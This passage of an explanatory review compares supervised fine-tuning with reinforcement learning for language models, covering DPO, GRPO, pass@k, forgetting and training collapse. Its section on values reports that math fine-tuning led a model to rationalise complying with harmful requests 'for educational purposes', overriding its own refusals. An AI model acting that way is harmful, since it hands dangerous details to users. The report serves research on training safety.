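DPO did badly even though the base model had written these answers itself, so the usual explanation, that DPO fails when the answers are unlikely under the model, doesn't fully explain the result. DPO may instead have failed because all the answers to a prompt shared the same faults. If every answer rambles, DPO teaches the model only what makes the best one slightly better than the others. GRPO keeps sampling as the model improves, so clean answers that were very rare at first can become common later in training. The two methods also used different learning rates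 and penalty strengths, so their scores don't isolate the effect of fresh samples.

PPO also samples new answers throughout training. It worked from the Llama base model, reaching 13.4, but left Qwen at −19.4, almost where it started. Since PPO relies on a learned value network and GRPO doesn't, poor value estimates may have caused Qwen's failure, as in the robot experiments. Bhaskar and colleagues didn't diagnose it. Their 40 training runs covered nearly as many settings, so the failure could also have been chance.

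### What the chat scores say about character

Creative writing gives the clearest sign that skipping SFT changes how a model writes. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama scored 49.0 after GRPO alone, 75.1 after SFT alone, and 80.9 after SFT and GRPO. By these scores, most of the advantage came from imitating Gemini's prose. The model trained from base had no such examples to copy and had to develop a style that the reward model scored highly.

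Training with a reward model amplifies the habits it rewards. In the Llama runs that began with SFT, GRPO made answers about 170 words longer on average. With planning, the share of answers that ended by trying to keep the conversation going, such as by offering to explain something else, rose by 23 percentage points, and the share in which the model praised its own work rose by 22. Without planning, those two habits grew less, but answers gained nearly seven bullet points each. The Llama model that skipped SFT also wrote longer answers as training continued. Bhaskar and colleagues counted the other habits only in models that began with SFT, so it is unclear whether a base model would develop them to the same degree.

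## Experiments that run reinforcement learning with and without supervised fine-tuning first

A reward model may score one style of answer higher, which makes it hard to tell what SFT contributed to a chat score. Mathematics problems and puzzles avoid this difficulty because a program can check the result. In the most careful experiment of this kind, a small base model that skipped SFT did as well on easy mathematics as one that had SFT first. It did worse on hard mathematics but kept more of its other abilities.

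Researchers disagree about why SFT makes a model lose some of its abilities. Some blame imitation itself. Others have shown that much of the loss disappears with better demonstrations, although the best demonstrations often come from a model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning.

### Starting reinforcement learning partway through pretraining

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text, about a fifth of it mathematics. They saved copies of the model along the way and trained each copy on mathematics problems in several ways:

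- reinforcement learning straight from the pretrained copy ("direct RL"), using GRPO with a reward for the correct final answer and a small reward for the right format
- SFT on one worked solution per problem
- SFT on one solution per problem, then reinforcement learning on the same problems
- SFT on every available solution, about 23 per problem, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards

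The researchers chose the pretraining data themselves, so they knew how much mathematics each copy of the model was trained on. They also ran every method until its scores stopped improving, so that none scored lower only because it needed more time.

After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the model solved about 2% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K at the first attempt (pass@1). Direct reinforcement learning (RL), which used no worked solutions in training after pretraining, raised this to about 18%. The 2% was measured using prompts with eight worked examples, which already show the model how to lay out an answer, so better formatting probably explains little of the gain. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL had a higher pass@1 than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one solution per problem, and about the same as SFT followed by RL.

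Bansal and colleagues then tested the models on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 percentage points, whether the model was trained on one solution per problem or many. Direct RL left the scores almost unchanged. However, the SFT data contained only mathematics, while a developer's usual SFT data covers many kinds of request. Broader SFT data might therefore lower the scores less.

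### Sharpening and expansion

Direct RL also raised pass@32, while RL after SFT raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Bansal and colleagues call training "expansion" if it raises pass@k at large *k*, and "sharpening" if it raises pass@1 while pass@k at large *k* stays the same or falls.

Suppose a model solves an algebra problem in 40% of attempts and a geometry problem in 5%. Its average pass@1 is 22.5%, and its average pass@32 is about 90%. If training raises the algebra rate to 80% but lowers the geometry rate to 1%, average pass@1 rises to 40.5% and average pass@32 falls to about 64%. The model has become more reliable on the algebra problem but now almost never solves the geometry problem, which it used to solve occasionally.

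Earlier researchers had argued that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly sharpens abilities the model already has. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the supervised fine-tuning that came first. They argue that the model has already been trained on solutions to the same problems, so reinforcement learning does little more than favour the most reliable ones. In their account, a model that has seen no solutions must find its own and discovers new approaches in the process.

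The paper doesn't test whether pass@32 fell during reinforcement learning because the model had already seen the solutions during SFT. Its results allow a simpler explanation, which is that reinforcement learning after SFT may have had little room left to improve pass@32. SFT had already raised it a great deal, and from about 10 billion tokens of pretraining onward, direct RL and SFT followed by reinforcement learning ended with similar pass@32 on GSM8K. Running SFT and reinforcement learning on different problems would help to decide between the two explanations. If pass@32 still fell, earlier exposure to the solutions couldn't be the cause.

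The runs with many solutions per problem are also evidence that imitation doesn't always narrow a model. SFT on about 23 solutions per problem beat direct RL on pass@8 and pass@32, and adding RL after SFT gave the best pass@1. Varied demonstrations seem to teach approaches that the model would rarely find by itself. Bansal and colleagues consider it unrealistic to get this many good solutions in most fields, because people or a stronger model would have to write them.

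### Failed runs and harder problems

Direct RL was unreliable on the earliest copies. According to a companion blog post from February, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), the researchers ran it four times on each of these copies, changing only the random seed, and reported the best run. Some of the other runs didn't improve on the pretrained model. The figure of 18% after 4 billion tokens is therefore the best of four runs, and a single attempt would probably score lower.

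The failures were also hard to spot because a successful and a failed run from the same copy had nearly identical reward curves on the training problems. On held-out problems, the failed run earned only the reward for correct formatting, and its pass@32 on GSM8K ended lower than before training. The instability disappeared by about 10 billion tokens.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, direct RL improved the pretrained model's scores by 5 to 10 percentage points but never caught up with SFT. To try to close the gap, Bansal and colleagues pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same text. Its scores were higher, but RL raised them no more than it had raised the smaller model's. When they instead added 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pretraining, direct RL matched SFT and came closer to SFT followed by RL.

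This fits the coverage argument, that reinforcement learning needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds. A pretrained copy's pass@k was a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. Sampling more answers per problem did not make up for a starting model that lacked this coverage. In a separate test, runs with 5 and 64 samples per problem ended at similar scores.

The extra pretraining text included about a billion tokens of worked solutions to MATH-style problems, so the model was trained on demonstrations during pretraining, mixed with other text. The original 50 billion tokens also drew on FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. These experiments show that a separate SFT stage can be unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence about models that have never seen demonstrations of any kind.

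Bansal and colleagues also combined SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) by averaging their updates at every training step. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem and preserved the model's general abilities, but pass@1 was lower than with direct RL or SFT alone. SFT evidently doesn't have to damage other abilities if something else keeps the model near its starting point.

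All of this comes from models with 1 or 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the assistants people use, and from one reinforcement-learning algorithm.

### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The wider dispute began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that reads text and images, on two tasks. One was the card game that Lambert describes, in which the model has to combine four cards to make 24, and the face cards change value between training and test. In the other, the model followed directions through real city streets, giving its moves as compass directions in training and as "left" or "right" in the test.

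The model first had a round of SFT. Chu and colleagues then continued with either reinforcement learning or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for both:

| Change between training and test | After the first SFT | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New card values, cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
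| New direction words, streets described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New direction words, streets shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards instead of black, shown as images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities instead of New York, shown as images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The rows for new direction words give the accuracy of single moves, and the other rows give the share of whole tasks completed. In every row, reinforcement learning raised the score and more SFT lowered it. But with new card values, the gains from reinforcement learning were only 3 or 4 points, and they depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback from a checker. Accuracy under the new card values rose by 6 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only half a point with one round.

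Every model in the table had SFT first, although people sometimes cite these results as a reason to skip it. When Chu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on the base model without SFT, every run of the card game failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checker couldn't extract a solution to reward. They concluded that SFT was necessary to stabilise this model's output format, but noted that DeepSeek had succeeded without SFT using a different base model. Too much SFT was also harmful, because reinforcement learning couldn't restore a heavily fine-tuned model's ability to handle new rules.

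Bansal and colleagues' much smaller model learned the format during reinforcement learning, while the larger Llama model did not. The smaller model received a small reward for formatting and was pretrained on data rich in mathematics, and either could explain the difference.

### Whether the demonstrations were at fault

An accuracy of 1.3% on the new direction words is too low to be ordinary confusion and suggests the model had stopped using that part of the instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this idea with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban prompts used in training always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", while the test prompts gave them new names, such as numbers.

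After supervised fine-tuning on answers alone, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of familiar puzzles but none of those with renamed moves. Lin and colleagues then gave it the renamed prompts but scored its answers by the old names, and it solved 93%. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the prompt's instruction about move names, which never changed during training.

Two changes to the demonstrations fixed most of this. One was to vary the prompts, for instance by giving the four moves random names in each example. The other was to show the reasoning as well as the answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

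| Training | Familiar Sokoban | Moves renamed as random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes | New card values (11, 12, 13) | Five cards instead of four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, reasoning shown | 100% | 22% | 28% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, varied prompts and reasoning | 100% | 100% | 40% | 89% | 29% |
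| Brief SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 10% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts taught the model to read the instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles. Demonstrated reasoning helped with those puzzles but left the model vulnerable to renamed moves. With both varied prompts and demonstrated reasoning, supervised fine-tuning beat reinforcement learning on all five tests.

This is strong evidence that fixed prompts caused much of the failure Chu and colleagues observed, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning, because Qwen3-8B generated the reasoning in the demonstrations after reinforcement learning on the same tasks. The reinforcement-learning runs began with ten steps of SFT, since the models earned almost no reward without it. At least one of Lin and colleagues' reinforcement-learning baselines was also poor, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved only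 43% of familiar Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning.

Other apparent failures of SFT come from stopping too early. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base improved at mathematics but gained little in some other subjects, and its instruction following got worse. Earlier researchers had stopped around this point. Over eight passes, most of the scores that had fallen rose above the base model's.

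Answer length followed the same course, rising sharply early in training, when the model was copying the look of long reasoning and often pursued unproductive ideas, then falling as accuracy recovered. Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of updates, a model trained for eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 61.7% on the AIME mathematics competition, while one trained for a single pass over 20,000 scored 48.0%.

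The content of the demonstrations mattered too. Ren and colleagues compared four datasets, each with about 20,000 examples, on Qwen3-14B-Base:

| Demonstrations | AIME (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (code) | GPQA (science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
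| The same, with the reasoning removed | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| A simple number game with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on human-written solutions to the same problems made the model worse on all four tests. Training on reasoning about a number game, which teaches almost no mathematics beyond arithmetic, nearly tripled its AIME score. The model apparently learned habits, such as checking its work and trying another approach, that it could use on other problems.

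Smaller models gained less from SFT, and the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, gained little or got worse on every test. Bansal and colleagues' main model was even smaller, so a larger model might lose less after SFT than theirs did. Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on Qwen3-14B-Base with the same problems and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because GRPO used a different amount of computation and is sensitive to the choice of reward.

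### Giving imitation as many answers as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on more answers than SFT does. GRPO may sample eight answers per problem, while an SFT dataset often has one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO, which raised its average score on twelve other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. They then trained the same base model with SFT, using answers from either the larger Qwen3-14B or the GRPO-trained model.

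With one correct answer per problem, SFT did worse than GRPO on the other reasoning tests. Answers from the GRPO-trained model worked better than those from the larger model, and a mixture with 70% from the GRPO-trained model worked best. Hou and colleagues then used as many correct answers for each problem as GRPO had produced, about 39,000 in all, which closed most of the gap. Adding about 98,000 wrong answers, to match everything GRPO had sampled, closed the rest. The wrong answers may have helped because many probably contained sound reasoning before the mistake. With a mixture of 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than GRPO.

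They attribute this to larger datasets containing more of the rare ways to solve a problem. They had another model label the methods in the answers and found 138, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more answers per problem used the uncommon methods more often on new tests and solved more questions with them. This agrees with Bansal and colleagues' finding that many solutions per problem raise pass@32.

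Answer format may still explain some of the gap between the methods. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the base model scored 9.2%, the GRPO-trained model 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem only 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the required format, and it is weak evidence of how well the model could reason.

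Together, the replies to Chu and colleagues show that the SFT loss doesn't by itself prevent a model from generalizing. They are less useful to a developer who wants to avoid reinforcement learning (RL), because the Lin and Hou teams both got their best results by training models to imitate one that had already gone through RL.

### Why training on a model's own answers preserves more

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, asked what a model loses when it learns something new. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They repeated this with dozens of settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. GRPO left the older abilities nearly intact. SFT could not reach similar scores on the new task without losing some of those abilities, and the loss was largest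 in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and for 96% in a small image-recognition network that the researchers could train many times. The size of the change in the network's weights predicted forgetting much less well. The divergence is useful in practice because a developer can measure it without knowing which older abilities to test.

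Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence small because it learns from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gets a question wrong 60% of the time, solves it with algebra 30% of the time and solves it with a diagram 10% of the time. Discarding the wrong answers leaves algebra at 75% and diagrams at 25%. Of all the policies that are always correct, this one is closest to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.92. Training on demonstrations that use only diagrams could also make the model always correct, but the divergence would be 2.30, far more than the task requires.

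Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct policy closest to the original model. The proof assumes ideal training steps, and ordinary gradient updates can behave differently. In Geodesic's toy model, the more common of two equally good approaches became even more dominant, whereas the closest policy would have kept their ratio unchanged. So reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to the original while still amplifying its most common behaviors.

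Reinforcement learning also learns from wrong answers, by making them less likely, but on the science questions Shenfeld and colleagues ruled this out as the reason it protected the older abilities. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much as SFT.

SFT can also cause little forgetting if its demonstrations require only a small change in the model. For the image-recognition network, the researchers calculated which correct labels would require the smallest change, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's results.

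Reinforcement learning should mostly preserve the model it starts from. If a developer runs SFT first, that includes whatever SFT added or damaged. Bansal and colleagues' general benchmarks suggest that reinforcement learning also preserves the base model when developers skip SFT. However, Shenfeld and colleagues' language models had already been through full assistant training, so their experiments don't show how well a base model's habits would survive.

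### Warm starts for agents

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained agents to act over many steps in one environment and tested them in others. The environments were Sokoban and three text simulations: WebShop, an online shop where the agent searches for the right product; ALFWorld, a household; and SciWorld, a laboratory.

Results on SciWorld show why developers run SFT before reinforcement learning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct almost never succeeded at SciWorld tasks, even after extensive reinforcement learning. SFT on expert demonstrations raised its success rate to 18%, and reinforcement learning could then add another 20 percentage points.

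The same SFT stage also included the model's own attempts at WebShop and ALFWorld, but nothing from Sokoban. Liu and colleagues ran identical reinforcement learning from models with and without this warm-up. The table shows success rates before and after reinforcement learning in a different environment:

| Trained on | Tested on | In the warm-up data? | Without warm-up | With warm-up |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
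| Sokoban | WebShop | Yes | 34.4% → 15.0% | 38.3% → 34.0% |
| Sokoban | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 20.0% |
| WebShop | ALFWorld | Yes | 25.8% → 10.8% | 21.9% → 17.0% |
| ALFWorld | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 14.0% | 14.1% → 9.8% |
| WebShop | Sokoban | No | 12.5% → 12.8% | 14.1% → 9.0% |

The warm-up protected skills in the environments it covered but made the Sokoban skill more fragile. Liu and colleagues give two different sets of figures for the remaining pair, training on ALFWorld and testing on WebShop, but the warm-up reduced the loss in both sets.

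Immediately after the warm-up, the Sokoban score was slightly higher than it was without the warm-up. It dropped only during later reinforcement learning on a different task, so a test right after the warm-up would have missed the harm.

Liu and colleagues didn't filter the model's own WebShop and ALFWorld attempts for success, so the warm-up protected those skills without showing the model how to do better. Practising a behaviour during SFT may be enough to make it more durable. If the same holds for an assistant's manner or its refusals, SFT on a wide range of conversations would protect them during later training on code, but they could be less protected in situations missing from the data than they would be without SFT. However, Sokoban is the only environment in the comparison that the warm-up data didn't cover, and its scores changed by only a few points. Both agents also started as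 instruct models, so neither had really skipped SFT.

### From mathematics to values

Ren and colleagues tested their models on harmful requests as well as reasoning, and theirs is the only result here that bears directly on safety. SFT on mathematical problems and solutions with long reasoning made the models comply much more often, but SFT on the same data without the reasoning had a much smaller effect. Before SFT, Qwen3-14B-Base often gave a short refusal. After SFT, it tended to begin with a warning, justify helping as "for educational purposes" and then provide the harmful details. An automatic detector found such rationalising in 6% of the base model's responses, 31% after SFT without the reasoning and 67% after SFT with it.

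The training data was mathematics and presumably included nothing about harmful requests. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles and now treated its own refusal as another. Training on mathematics can therefore change how a model responds to an ethical choice. But the comparison varied the demonstrations, and every trained model in it had SFT, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning on the same problems would have been safer, especially since reinforcement learning also rewards persistence.

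Going further would require arguing that values change in the same way as skills. Shenfeld and colleagues' results make this plausible. If a small KL divergence on mathematics problems means that a model has kept its knowledge of history, it may also have kept its honesty. Their tests included TruthfulQA but didn't check whether a model keeps its opinions or refusals, and an average over ordinary prompts can miss a large change in rare situations. Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob showed how a rising reward can conceal such a change.

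Even if values persist the way skills do, direct RL on mathematics would preserve only the base model's mixture of personas, which is not yet the dependable character of an assistant.

Pass@32 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 32 answers is right, which makes sense when a program can pick out the right one, but for harmful requests the worst answer matters most. A model that gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time has about a 28% chance of giving at least one in 32 attempts. Direct RL may better preserve a model's range of behaviour, which is usually an advantage in mathematics. Whether it helps safety depends on what the rarer behaviours are.

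## Experiments on training collapse and the length of supervised fine-tuning

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to stabilize the reinforcement learning that follows. Some runs that skipped SFT did fail, including several that Bansal and colleagues started from early pretraining checkpoints. But if SFT goes on too long, the model may score higher before reinforcement learning and lower after it. Sometimes its performance collapses, as can happen to a pretrained robot policy when online training begins.

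Most experiments on this problem vary the length of SFT but never omit it, so they measure the effect of the amount of SFT. The few that include a model without SFT have opposite results on different tasks.

### Better before reinforcement learning, worse after it

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming, on 5,000 problems with worked reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They saved copies after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data). Each copy then had the same 400 steps of GRPO on other problems, with eight answers per group, a reward only for passing every test of the code, and no KL penalty. The table gives averages over three random seeds:

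| Epochs of SFT | Entropy before GRPO (nats) | Pass@1 before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO, fuller test | Pass@10 after GRPO, fuller test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

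A nat is about 1.44 bits. Aphale and Liu measured entropy only at the point where the answer begins, so their measurement is a rough guide to how varied whole programs are.

A developer who picked the copy with the highest pass@1 would choose the one fine-tuned for 5.8 epochs, which was the worst starting point for GRPO in every seed. That copy also stopped improving sooner. In one seed, its pass@10 peaked at step 50, while the copy fine-tuned for one epoch kept improving until step 250.

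In the fuller test, which used 128 answers per problem instead of 20, the gap between the shortest and longest SFT shrank from 32.5 percentage points to 4.4. Every copy scored lower after GRPO than before, and the copy with 1.9 epochs did best. The longest SFT led to the worst result in both tests, but their estimates of the loss differ so much that the larger one warrants caution.

### When every answer earns the same reward

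GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so eight answers that are all wrong, or all right, teach the model nothing.

For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the chance that all *g* answers earn the same reward is

$$P(\text{no signal}) = (1-p)^g + p^g$$

With eight answers and a low success rate, the second term is tiny, so the chance exceeds one half when (1 − *p*)⁸ is above 0.5. This happens when *p* is below 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or about 8.3%.

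Aphale and Liu also calculate the average variance of the rewards within a group. If a fraction *m* of the answers is correct, the variance is *m*(1 − *m*). Averaging over the possible values of *m* gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_G^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{g-1}{g}$$

| Success rate | Groups of eight with no signal | Average reward variance | Where the rate occurred |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 41.3% | 1.5% | 0.212 | DeepSeek-Coder after 5.8 epochs of SFT, before GRPO |
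| 18.7% | 19% | 0.133 | Qwen after 5.8 epochs of SFT, before GRPO |
| 8.5% | 49% | 0.068 | The same Qwen copy at GRPO step 50, one seed |
| 2.0% | 85% | 0.017 | The same Qwen copy at GRPO step 200, one seed |

These percentages are estimates, because Aphale and Liu put the average success rate on their test problems into a formula meant for a single problem and did not count the training groups that had no signal. This method can underestimate the share of such groups. For example, if a model solves half its problems 20% of the time and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 10%. The formula then gives 43% of groups with no signal, but the true figure is 58%.

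Larger groups lower the threshold, to 4.2% with 16 answers and 2.1% with 32. In their conference slides, Aphale and Liu dismiss this as a remedy because doubling the group only halves the threshold. Still, at a success rate of 2%, moving from eight answers to 32 would cut the share of groups with no signal from 85% to 52%, though it would require four times as many samples. That might help a struggling run, but they didn't test it.

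### The proposed cycle of collapse

Aphale and Liu explain the failure as a cycle with five stages:

1. Long SFT concentrates the model's probability on a few continuations, so its entropy falls.
2. During GRPO, the model writes nearly identical answers within each group, and its success rate falls towards zero.
3. Most groups then contain only wrong answers, so the variance of their rewards almost disappears.
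4. Without differences in reward, GRPO can't steer the model towards correct answers.
5. Leftover momentum from earlier updates and the routine shrinking of weights keep changing the model, which damages it further and starts the cycle again.

The later stages fit the arithmetic, but the second stage doesn't fit the scores well. At step 200, the copy trained for 5.8 epochs had a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@10 of 17.6%. With a 2% success rate, ten independent attempts would include at least one correct answer 18.3% of the time, compared with 2% for ten identical attempts. The measured pass@10 is close to the figure for independent attempts, so although correct answers had become rare, the model wasn't simply repeating itself.

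The threshold also can't explain how the decline began. Pass@1 fell from 18.7% to 8.5% within the first 50 steps, when most groups should still have had some signal. The lack of signal better explains why the model recovered so little afterwards. But its pass@10 still rose from 17.6% at step 200 to 33.1% at step 400, so it had not stopped learning completely.

Aphale and Liu suggest two warning signs of collapse: entropy below 0.18 nats before GRPO, and a drop in entropy of more than half between GRPO steps 10 and 150. Stopping a run at step 150 would save 62.5% of its compute. But with the seed used to set the cutoffs, the first sign flagged the copy fine-tuned for 1.9 epochs, which did best in the fuller test, and missed the copy fine-tuned for 3.8 epochs, which did worse.

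### A model that stayed stable, and two remedies that failed

The same procedure caused no collapse in DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Its pass@1 before GRPO ranged from 35.1% after one epoch to 41.3% after 5.8 epochs, more than four times the threshold. In the fuller test, GRPO slightly raised the pass@10 of all four copies, to between 84.1% and 88.4%, so longer SFT did them little harm.

This contrast supports the idea that a model needs to start with a success rate well above the threshold, but it can't establish the cause, because the two models also differ in size, pretraining and entropy. The starting success rate alone also would not have predicted which Qwen copy would fail, since every copy started at about twice the threshold and the one with the largest margin did worst.

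Aphale and Liu tried two remedies on Qwen, each with one seed. Adding a KL penalty, tested only at β = 0.01, lowered the best pass@10 from 52.7% to 46.1% for the copy fine-tuned for 5.8 epochs, and from 82.4% to 68.4% for the copy fine-tuned for one epoch. If the reference was the SFT model, as is usual, the penalty would have kept the damaged copy close to the narrow behavior it started with.

The other remedy, label smoothing, changes SFT so that the model learns to leave a little probability for every token in its vocabulary. It raised entropy, and the model began GRPO with a pass@1 of 60.0%, the highest in the study, but its best pass@10 during GRPO was 21.4%, the lowest. Aphale and Liu conclude that label smoothing added the wrong kind of entropy, because it spread probability over arbitrary tokens instead of plausible solutions. The threshold can't explain this failure, since fewer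 than 2% of groups should lack a signal when a model succeeds 60% of the time.

Other runs have recovered from collapse. In *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, entropy began to fall sharply while reward was still rising. Returning to a copy of the model saved before the collapse and adding a stronger reward for varied output restored both entropy and progress. Aphale and Liu, by contrast, started from a copy whose output SFT had already narrowed.

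Every model in the study had at least one epoch of SFT. The trend can't be extended to zero epochs, because a base model that has never learned the required format may have a much lower success rate.

### When more SFT ends worse than none

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models on mathematics, using more than a million GPU hours, and included a base model without SFT. SFT greatly raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base. After GRPO, however, the versions with repeated SFT scored lower than the version that had skipped SFT, and their scores fell as the number of SFT epochs rose.

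The choice of demonstrations could reverse this result. SFT on the longest solutions improved the score after GRPO, and a mixture of 10,000 long and 10,000 short solutions gave the best Qwen result in the study. Most other selections left the final score unchanged or lowered it. The short solutions resembled what the models already wrote, so they were easy to learn and quickly raised scores, but they left less for reinforcement learning to build on.

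Kang and colleagues gave each model at least four GRPO runs and reported the best performance. Their scores therefore measure how well each starting point could perform, but not how often a run would fail. Two of their models, from Llama and Mistral, were instruct models that had already had SFT, so only the Qwen results are evidence about skipping it.

In most experiments, training for two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them, even after GRPO. But in one case, eight epochs scored higher than two before GRPO and lower after it. Ren and colleagues' large gains from eight epochs came from models that had no reinforcement learning afterwards, so their recipe may not suit a model that will go through it.

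To choose a starting point without running GRPO on all of them, Kang and colleagues propose two measurements. One is the SFT loss on examples held out of training, which rises when the model begins to memorise. The other is pass@64, which indicates how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally. The table shows how well each measurement ranked the models by their scores after GRPO, where 1 would be a perfect match:

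| Models compared | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama, different amounts of SFT | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, different amounts of SFT | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, different SFT examples | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Mistral, different SFT examples | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also supports watching held-out loss. It found that the best time to switch to reinforcement learning is usually when this loss has levelled off, although a small rise did no harm on some data. Pass@64 would have been less useful to Aphale and Liu, because their five Qwen copies all scored between 89.7% and 93.2%.

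### Too little and too much

Very short SFT can also fail. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) taught a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to run Python code while solving math problems. They trained it on examples from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, then started reinforcement learning from copies saved after 1, 8 and 16 epochs.

The copies fine-tuned for 1 and 16 epochs both collapsed, while the copy fine-tuned for 8 kept improving. After one epoch, the model called the tool often but used it badly. In one early example, it stayed in the same failing loop for more than 80 calls. Rewards for correct answers didn't fix these habits, and Cheng and colleagues believe reinforcement learning amplified them.

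The copy trained for 16 epochs had a higher pass@1 than the one trained for 8, so pass@1 didn't reveal the problem, which was a mismatch between two programs. Developers commonly use one program to generate answers quickly and another to calculate the updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This mismatch was about five times as large after 16 epochs as after 8. Cheng and colleagues attribute it to partial overfitting to the teacher's examples. They also report that the tool's output, which the model didn't write, makes the model more prone to produce extremely unlikely tokens, and these make reinforcement learning harder.

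Stability depended on the number of updates per batch as well as the length of SFT. Training collapsed when the researchers made four updates from each batch of answers, because the later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model. Making one update per batch prevented this. The starting model had already been fully trained as a reasoning assistant, so even the shortest SFT run tested the effect of too little SFT for a new skill, not of skipping SFT altogether.

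Other experiments also favour a middle range of SFT lengths, though its position varies. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), SFT came before on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's token probabilities. Distillation reached a peak accuracy of 30.9% after 25 steps of SFT, 35.1% after 75 and 35.4% after 150, while 348 steps brought no further gain. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could restore abilities lost during SFT only when it started from copies of the model saved between steps 420 and 1,200.

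### Large updates that achieve little

Long SFT can limit later learning in ways other than through a missing reward signal. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter base model either 2 or 32 epochs of SFT on mathematics, then ran GRPO. The longer SFT cut entropy from 0.184 to 0.024. It gave a slightly better average score before GRPO (10.0 against 9.1) but a worse one afterwards (14.9 against 17.0).

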